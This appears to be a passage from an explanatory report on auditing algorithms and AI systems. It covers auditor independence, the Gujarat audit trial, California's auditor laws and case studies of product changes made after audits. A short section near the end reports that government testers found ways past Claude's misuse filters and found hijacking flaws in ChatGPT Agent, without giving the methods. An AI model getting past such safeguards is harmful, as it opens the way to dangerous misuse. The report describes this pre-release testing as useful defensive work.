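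A weak audit may also do more harm than none, because people trust it. Most people will learn about an audit from a line in the news. AP (2026) summarised the November assessment by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. This fairly describes the central estimate, but someone who reads only that line won't learn that the figure could be 1.3 or 3. The October review is easier to misuse. A company could truthfully announce that independent reviewers agreed its risk was low, and leave out that they found its evidence far from adequate.

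The assurance levels are meant to prevent this by stating how confident the auditor is in each conclusion. They would help most if the company had to repeat the level, the auditor's access and any redactions wherever it cited the result. But neither the levels nor the wording of a report can make up for questions that nobody investigated. The seven questions at OpenAI covered one incident, and the October reviewers examined one section of one report, so a reader who wants to know whether either company is safe overall has to consider what each investigation left out as well as what it found.

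## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors

An auditor who depends on a company for access or fees has a reason to go easy on it, and most auditors of platforms and AI developers depend on the company for one or both. Their findings can still be correct, but how much readers should trust those findings depends on the details of the arrangement.

### Five parts of independence

An auditor's independence depends on at least five things: who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who may publish the findings, and what other business the auditor has with the company being audited. The table compares three cases on these points: a consultancy hired by a vendor, a non-profit with free access to a developer's models, and a journalist who has no agreement with the company.

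| | ORCAA, auditing the job-screening vendor HireVue | METR, assessing Anthropic in November 2026 | ProPublica, testing the reoffending score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | HireVue | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | ProPublica |
| Payment | HireVue | None from Anthropic, but free use of its models | ProPublica |
| Scope | HireVue | METR, within the access Anthropic allowed | ProPublica |
| Publication | HireVue | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | ProPublica |
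| Other business | Possible repeat work | METR staff based at Anthropic, social ties | None known |

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Outsider Oversight* that ORCAA reviewed the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The academics pymetrics hired let the company help frame the questions, but they published their methods in full, so readers could at least judge the work.

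ProPublica was the most independent of the three, but it had no right to inspect the model. A journalist may also prefer a striking finding to a dull one, so an auditor independent of the company can still have an interest in the result.

### Does payment bias the findings?

The argument that it does has five steps:

1. The company chooses its auditor and can replace it next year.
2. The company usually wants a favourable report.
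3. Auditors who write unfavourable reports therefore lose work to more lenient ones.
4. Readers can seldom tell a lenient audit from an accurate one, so leniency costs an auditor little.
5. Over time, findings shift in companies' favour, even if no auditor sets out to lie.

An auditor that vouches for a bad system may face lawsuits and lose the trust of all its clients. How much this discourages leniency depends largely on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a critical report carries a 50% risk of losing a client worth $500,000 a year for five years, an expected loss of $1.25 million. If a scandal would cost the firm $50 million, it can expect to lose less money by being lenient whenever the chance of exposure is below 2.5%.

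Most of the studies that Raji, Xu and colleagues collect from other industries support the critics. Car owners were less likely to return to emissions-testing stations that had failed their cars. Stations with more opportunities to sell other services passed more cars that should have failed. One study of takeovers, however, found no such effect on the quality of independent experts' reports. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen sold both audits and consulting to the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. The scandal destroyed Andersen, but the threat to its reputation had not been enough to restrain it.

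Fear of liability can also lead auditors to say less instead of checking more. The large accounting firms that do most of Europe's platform audits declined to judge compliance with some of the most disputed duties, perhaps partly for this reason. The argument about payment is weakest when the client wants to hear bad news, as an employer might before it buys a hiring tool.

### The Gujarat trial

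The best experimental evidence comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire auditors, who were supposed to measure emissions three times a year.

The scheme had strict formal rules. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

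The trial covered 473 plants and put a random half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

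Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks of the same plants found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from better firms joining the trial.

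Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at other plants. A few very high readings at the other plants account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations severely. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its responses to readings less than 50% over it.

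Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules together, so they can't say which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

### Would it work for algorithms?

Algorithm auditors have similar incentives, and some of their results would be just as easy to check. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the original records in a day or two, if the employer had kept them.

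Other findings are harder to check. Gujarat's auditors misreported a number that had a legal limit, but an algorithm auditor can be lenient without misreporting anything, by accepting a narrow scope or the company's own definition of a "timely" answer to a complaint. A back-check that used the same scope and definition would confirm the auditor's result.

Gujarat also had more than 30 audit firms to choose from and a regulator that plants had reason to fear, since about 10% of them had their power or water cut off as a penalty at least once in the year before the trial. New York's hiring law has had no comparable enforcement. Learning how a large platform works takes much longer than sampling a chimney, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need to learn how a business works. They also warn that the trial's effects could fade if back-checkers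 began to collude with auditors.

### Audit-washing

German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares audit-washing to greenwashing: a company gets to "claim credit without doing the work". Several conditions invite it:

- The company sets the criteria. Under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Google had to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme, which judged it against its own goals. One suggested perfect compliance, although several courts had ruled against Google's services during the same period.
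- A narrow result stands in for a broad one. The face-recognition company Clearview AI advertised itself as "100% accurate" across demographic groups, citing a civil-liberties group's test method. As Raji, Xu and colleagues point out, accuracy had no bearing on the legal disputes over how Clearview had collected its photographs.
- The company controls what readers see, as HireVue did.
- Nobody has to act on the findings.

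Facebook's civil rights audit of 2020 met the last condition but is a borderline case. The auditors published an 89-page report that severely criticised the company, so the audit was hardly a whitewash. But Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would not make every change they called for, and nothing obliged it to.

### Remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence from other industries | Difficulty with algorithms |
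|---|---|---|
| Accreditation: only approved auditors may work | Gujarat certified its auditors, and 29% of readings were still falsely compliant | Tests competence more than independence |
| Assignment by a public body | Part of the successful Gujarat package | Few firms can examine a large platform or AI developer |
| Pooled fees: companies pay into a fund, which pays auditors | Part of the same package | Someone has to set fair fees for very different systems |
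| Rotation of auditors, and cooling-off periods before they can work for a client | In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with factories they already knew; studies of rotation in accounting are mixed | Each new auditor has to learn the system again |
| An overseer that inspects and punishes auditors | Accounting firms that the US overseer could inspect did better audits than those it could not | Needs agreed standards and expert staff |

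In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees auditors. Congress created it in 2002 after the Enron scandal and gave it the power to decide who may audit public companies, to investigate auditors and to fine them. The evidence in its favour is weaker than a trial would provide, because the audit firms it could not inspect mostly audited foreign companies and may have differed in other ways from the firms it did inspect. Raji, Xu and colleagues recommend a similar board for AI, which could also ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

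These remedies work better together. Random assignment won't produce proper tests if the fee is too low to pay for them, and a fixed fee does little if the company can still pick a lenient auditor.

For hiring tools, a city could collect a flat fee from employers, assign auditors at random and have a second auditor redo one audit in five. If redoing an audit costs as much as the original, this adds 20% to the total cost. Engineers would have to keep the data extract, the version identifier and the analysis code so that the second auditor could repeat the analysis. Few organisations have the expertise to audit frontier developers, so pooled fees and an overseer look more realistic for them than random assignment.

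### California's two laws

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and both let companies keep choosing and paying their own. Neither law requires any company to undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

The first, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also create procedures for suspending them for reasons such as conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. An earlier version, according to the California Assembly, would have set up a separate standards commission, but the final law leaves the work to the agency.

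A designated organisation may charge market-rate fees to the company it assesses, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favour the company, but a critical auditor can still lose next year's contract. Companies have some reason to volunteer for an audit, because a court hearing a claim about harm from an AI system must treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive.

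CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the registry law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so a journalist who tests only a product's outputs is probably outside it. Registered auditors must follow several rules:

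- They may not audit their own work or have an interest in the company that would impair their independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such an interest.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company on the subject of the audit.
- Their reports must list anything within the scope that they did not assess, and any important gaps in their evidence or access.
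- They must keep the supporting evidence for at least ten years.

Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

The auditor gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require either to publish it. Licensed accountants satisfy the law's independence and reporting rules if they cover the required subjects and follow their profession's standards. The state's accountancy board investigates accountants suspected of violations.

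Registration fees could exclude small non-profits. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the bill at $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered all of that and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year.

### Certifiers, training and the supply of auditors

Accreditation is further along for certificates of AI management. Companies can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It came out on 7 July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). ANAB, the US accreditation body, already lists it among its requirements for certifiers in *ISO/IEC 42001 Artifical Intelligence Management System (AIMS)*.

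The British accreditation body, UKAS, has completed a pilot programme for these certifiers. During 2025, UKAS listed seven as close to accreditation and 12 more as in progress. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that it was the first certifier with accreditation from the American, British and Dutch bodies. Companies still choose and pay their certifier.

Little is known about how many people can audit an algorithm itself. *Who Audits the Auditors?* identified 438 people at 189 organisations in 2022 whose work involved or related to such audits. Of the 152 who answered a survey, only 56 had taken part in an audit of an AI system. This was not a census, and demand has grown since then as new laws have taken effect. A few firms, such as the large accounting firms in Europe and DCI Consulting in New York, do much of the legally required work.

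Formal training for auditors has only recently begun to develop. PECB (2026) reports that in August 2026 it became the first body in the world accredited by UKAS to certify auditors of AI management systems. Its certificate covers the management standard, so it is little evidence that the holder can test a ranking algorithm. California's registry law requires each audit team to have the necessary skills among its members. It sets no exam, but the agency may add its own standards of competence.

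## Whether scrutiny changes products

Even a skilled, independent auditor can publish an accurate finding that nobody acts on. People who say that an audit "worked" may mean that the auditor found a fault, that the company admitted it, that somebody changed the product, or that the people affected are better off. Suppose an auditor reports that the résumé tool has an impact ratio of 0.70. The vendor accepts the finding and adjusts the tool so that it passes 26% of the men instead of 30%, while still passing 21% of the women. The ratio rises to 0.81, which meets the four-fifths rule, but no more women get interviews than before.

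Companies don't always reach these outcomes in order. Meta, for example, changed how it delivers housing advertisements while denying wrongdoing.

| Case | Fault admitted? | Product changed? | People better off? | Comparison behind the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-analysis services | Partly | Yes, on the audited task | Disputed | Companies not named in the first audit |
| US health-risk score | Developer confirmed it on its own data | Repair worked on stored records | Not measured | Old and new scores for the same patients |
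| Meta's housing ads | No | Yes | Doubtful | Identical ads with and without the correction |
| Dutch student-grant checks | Yes, with an apology | Agency stopped using the score | Compensation plan | None |
| Safeguards of new AI models | Yes | Yes, by the companies' own account | Not measured | None |

### Face-analysis services

In 2017 Gender Shades tested Microsoft, IBM and Face++ services that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The companies received the results that December, and the researchers published them with the companies' names in February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and the other two after about 190.

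A follow-up in August 2018 repeated the test and found that the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. It also tested services from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's 22.5%.

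This comparison is better than most in the field, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their 2018 results show that they were behind but can't show whether they had improved. The researchers had also chosen the first three companies partly for their market position, so those companies may have had more money and staff to fix the fault.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested three services in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. By then Amazon had also been publicly audited, but Clarifai had not. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served groups.

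| | Guessing gender | Estimating age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in the first audit | 0.25 | 29.5 |
| Amazon, in the follow-up | 0.50 | 29.1 |
| Clarifai, in neither | 19.1 | 11.2 |

Raji, Gebru and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the task that auditors tested in public. The gender results fit this well. The age results are weaker evidence because there was no earlier measurement, so the gaps might once have been even larger. The researchers also worked out each celebrity's age from the photograph's upload date, which would give the wrong age for old pictures.

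People disagree about whether anyone benefited. Raji, Gebru and colleagues point out that software that classifies people as men or women can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it is accurate, and that police forces could use improved face analysis against the groups for which it used to be less accurate. Companies later did more than reduce error rates. In 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon stopped police from using its service, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire features that guess gender and age. These decisions also followed years of campaigning and, in 2020, mass protests against police violence, so they can't be attributed to the audits alone.

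### The health-risk score

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial score that US hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The score used a patient's predicted cost over the following year as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the score ranked them as healthier than they were.

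At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically for the extra-care programme. Black patients at that cut-off had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers reported the finding to the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than the white patients. Together they then tried a score that predicted a mixture of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

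This test of the repair is hard to fault because it compares two scores on the same patients. The researchers had the score, its inputs, and each patient's later costs and illnesses, so they could trace the problem to what the model predicted.

But the 84% reduction in bias was measured on stored records. The study doesn't report whether hospitals received the new score, whether more Black patients joined the programme, or whether their health improved. People often cite it as an audit that fixed a biased algorithm, which is more than its evidence shows. In October 2019, New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the developer's parent company, asking it to show that the product did not discriminate.

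### Meta's housing advertisements

An advertiser can aim a housing ad at everyone in a city and still reach mostly one group, because Meta's software decides which of those people see it. Starting in 2016, journalists and academics documented discrimination in Facebook's advertising. A 2019 settlement with fair-housing groups made Facebook change its tools, but a later audit found that the replacement for one of them still produced skewed audiences.

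In June 2022 Meta settled a lawsuit by the US Justice Department. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the highest the law allowed (Reuters, 2022). The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size. The more important term required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System and meet numerical targets under court supervision.

**How the correction works.** Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the system, which runs whenever an advertiser labels an ad as housing:

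1. Meta takes the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and counts all the ads they saw in the past 30 days. If women saw 55% of those ads and men 45%, this is the baseline.
2. Once the housing ad is running, Meta measures who has seen it so far. Say that women account for 70% of the viewings and men for 30%.
3. It adds up the differences from the baseline and halves the total. Here the "variance" is ½ × (15 + 15), or 15%, which means that 15% of the viewings would have to move from women to men.
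4. The software then raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to close the gap.

The bids matter because ads compete in an auction each time a user opens a page. An ad's value in the auction is its bid times the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. Suppose the bid is $2, the chance is 1% and the quality score is 0.005. The ad's value is then 0.025, and it loses to a rival ad with a value of 0.028. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.25, the value rises to 0.030 and the ad wins.

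Users state their own sex. Meta estimates race from surnames and neighbourhoods, as some hiring auditors do, and adds random noise to protect privacy. The module that adjusts the bids does not receive any individual's race or sex.

Meta's settlement sets two limits on variance, 10% and 5%, and specifies the share of housing ads that must stay within each. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports how Meta performed against these targets from May to August 2024. The table shows the results for ads with more than 1,000 views.

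| | Required share of ads | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all four targets for ads with at least 300 viewings. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, last updated in January 2025, lists five such reports, the latest from late 2024. According to the department, court supervision was due to last until 27 June 2026, so those reports cover only part of it.

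Meta proposed and pays Guidehouse, the consultancy that checked its figures, though the Justice Department had to agree to the choice. Guidehouse recalculated the shares from totals that Meta supplied, and its results matched Meta's. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals. Guidehouse also tested the calculation on invented data and checked whether small samples could have changed the result. It ran no test ads and received no information about cost.

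In an outside test, Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which switched on the correction. They advertised non-housing products, such as a hair product, golf and university courses, because Meta may reject a housing ad without the label. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget.

In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average of the corrected ads, which makes those ads look close to it. The raw figures are therefore more convincing. Without the correction, 60 to 65% of views of the hair-product ad were by Black users, compared with 43 to 44% when it ran as a housing ad.

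The correction also reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12.0%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, the system narrowed the gap without helping either group, because both saw the ad less. But when the researchers instead split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex, they reached more people in every group in most of the tests.

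The targets allow such results because they are based on viewings instead of people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, whatever its size. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all viewings, so a company could in theory exempt those ads and still meet the 81% target for race. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta did this.

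Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which it had no binding targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55 to 60% of the viewings still went to Black users, not much less than with no correction. The voluntary extension therefore had little measurable effect in this test, although the test used one ad shown to three audiences.

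### The Dutch student-grant checks

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a score to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming that they lived away from their parents. DUO calculated the score using simple rules, without machine learning. Students got more points if they were younger, were in vocational education or lived close to their parents. DUO scored more than 350,000 students.

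After concerns about bias arose, DUO gave its data to the non-profit Algorithm Audit. It also asked the national statistics office how many students in each category had a non-European migration background. The office supplied totals rounded to the nearest ten, so the auditors could measure group differences without learning any individual's origin. The auditors found that the rules had disadvantaged students with that background. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan.

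The auditors later checked whether they could have found the problem without any data on origin. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, describe software that repeatedly splits students into clusters, looking for those with unusual rates of "high risk" labels. They tried it on about 215,000 students from 2014:

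| Cluster | Labelled high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational students, living closer to their parents | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| University students | 3% | 10% |

The software used the same three characteristics as DUO's rules, so it was bound to find that some combinations scored higher. It could show an auditor where to look, but linking the first cluster to migration still required the statistics office's figures.

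This case went further than the others, because the government admitted the fault, DUO stopped using the score and there is a plan to compensate students. There is no comparison group, but the government apologized in a 2024 letter to parliament about the auditors' study, so the link between the study and the response is fairly clear. It still took more than ten years for anyone to act, and compensating students years later doesn't undo a wrongful accusation.

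### Faults found before an AI model's release

Government institutes sometimes test AI models or their safeguards before release. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested early versions of the filters that stop Claude from helping with dangerous requests. The testers found several ways past the filters, including one that worked on many kinds of request, and Anthropic redesigned part of the system in response.

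OpenAI reported the same month that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes. The American centre found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of it. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but the centre had tested the released product.

These are changes to products, and a fix before release can prevent harm altogether. But the companies chose which faults to describe, so readers can't tell how many of the faults the institutes found were never fixed. Blocking one attack also doesn't show that the next one will be harder. The institutes could measure this by giving a fresh team equal time against the old and new safeguards and publishing how many attacks succeeded against each.

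### Which audits lead to accountability

Birhane and colleagues compared the effects of audits by academics, journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They found that journalists' audits had the largest effects, leading to legal action and to the end of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients when allocating livers. Campaign groups also brought about changes, often through the courts. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union won an order that stopped an algorithm from cutting benefits for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, with exceptions such as Gender Shades.

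Some researchers argue that audits achieve more when they name a company, identify a specific fault and make a specific demand. Who does the audit, and whether it happens before or after launch, seems to matter less. Many academic papers only measure the problem, while journalists and campaigners also look for people who have been harmed and press for a remedy.

This advice is plausible, but the evidence can't show how often any kind of audit succeeds. For audits by journalists, Birhane and colleagues examined two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, which are known partly because their investigations had consequences. The researchers also counted effects as generously as possible, including press coverage, which by itself doesn't change a product.

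### Publicity, law, numbers and authority

Publicity probably explains much of the response to Gender Shades. The companies were competitors, customers could compare them by name, and none faced a lawsuit over the results. But publicity works only if the audience can act on the finding. New York's published hiring ratios gave applicants little reason to avoid an employer, because most employers had published nothing.

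**Legal threat** has the most direct support as a reason companies change their products. Meta ran the same system for housing, jobs and credit, but the outside test showed a clear correction only for housing, where a court could enforce the targets. HireVue's case also supports this explanation. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue commissioned an audit but announced changes only after EPIC, a privacy group, complained to a federal regulator.

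A larger settlement does not necessarily change a product more. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that its platforms addicted and harmed children (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). The agreement includes five years of independent auditing. EPIC objects that much of the agreement only requires Meta to deliver features it already claimed to offer. A company can fully comply with such terms without changing the underlying system much.

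A repeatable metric lets an outsider check whether a repair worked, and the face-analysis, health and Meta cases all had one. The company can also see from the metric what it can ignore. Meta's engineers had to balance viewings, but nothing in their targets stopped the number of people reached from falling. The Meta tests can't separate the effect of the metric from the effect of court backing, because the housing ads had both.

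**An engineer with the authority to fix the fault** is the explanation with the least evidence, since none of these studies compared companies with and without such a person. It is still plausible, because only the developer could change what the health score predicted, and OpenAI could not have closed a security flaw in a day if the fix had needed months of approvals. The type of fault also matters. An engineer can retrain a face classifier without costing the company much revenue, but a fairer ad system may reduce what advertisers get for their money, so management usually decides whether to make that change.

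### The audits nobody writes about

All these cases are well known because something happened afterwards. Suppose researchers carry out 100 audits and 10 lead to a change. If they write up what happened after 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90, a reader of the 17 write-ups will conclude that 47% of audits lead to a change, when the true figure is 10%. Nobody knows the real numbers, because researchers have little reason to return to a product that hasn't changed, and a company that ignored a finding won't announce it.

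Selection can also hide successes. A company may quietly fix a fault before a report appears, or drop a product because it expects an audit.

Studies that measure a product again after an audit are still rare, and the recent ones on Meta and the Dutch grants each cover only one organisation. Europe's yearly platform audits have no comparison group, and none of this work used the random assignment that made the Gujarat factory trial informative.

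Researchers could run a similar trial on algorithms. They could test 20 hiring tools in the same month, send each vendor its results, and publish the results for a random 10 immediately and the rest six months later. Just before the second publication, they would retest all 20 on new applicants. If the tools named first had improved more, publicity would be the likely reason. The researchers would have to announce the plan beforehand, so that they could not quietly abandon it if nothing changed. They would also have to immediately publish any fault too dangerous to withhold for six months.
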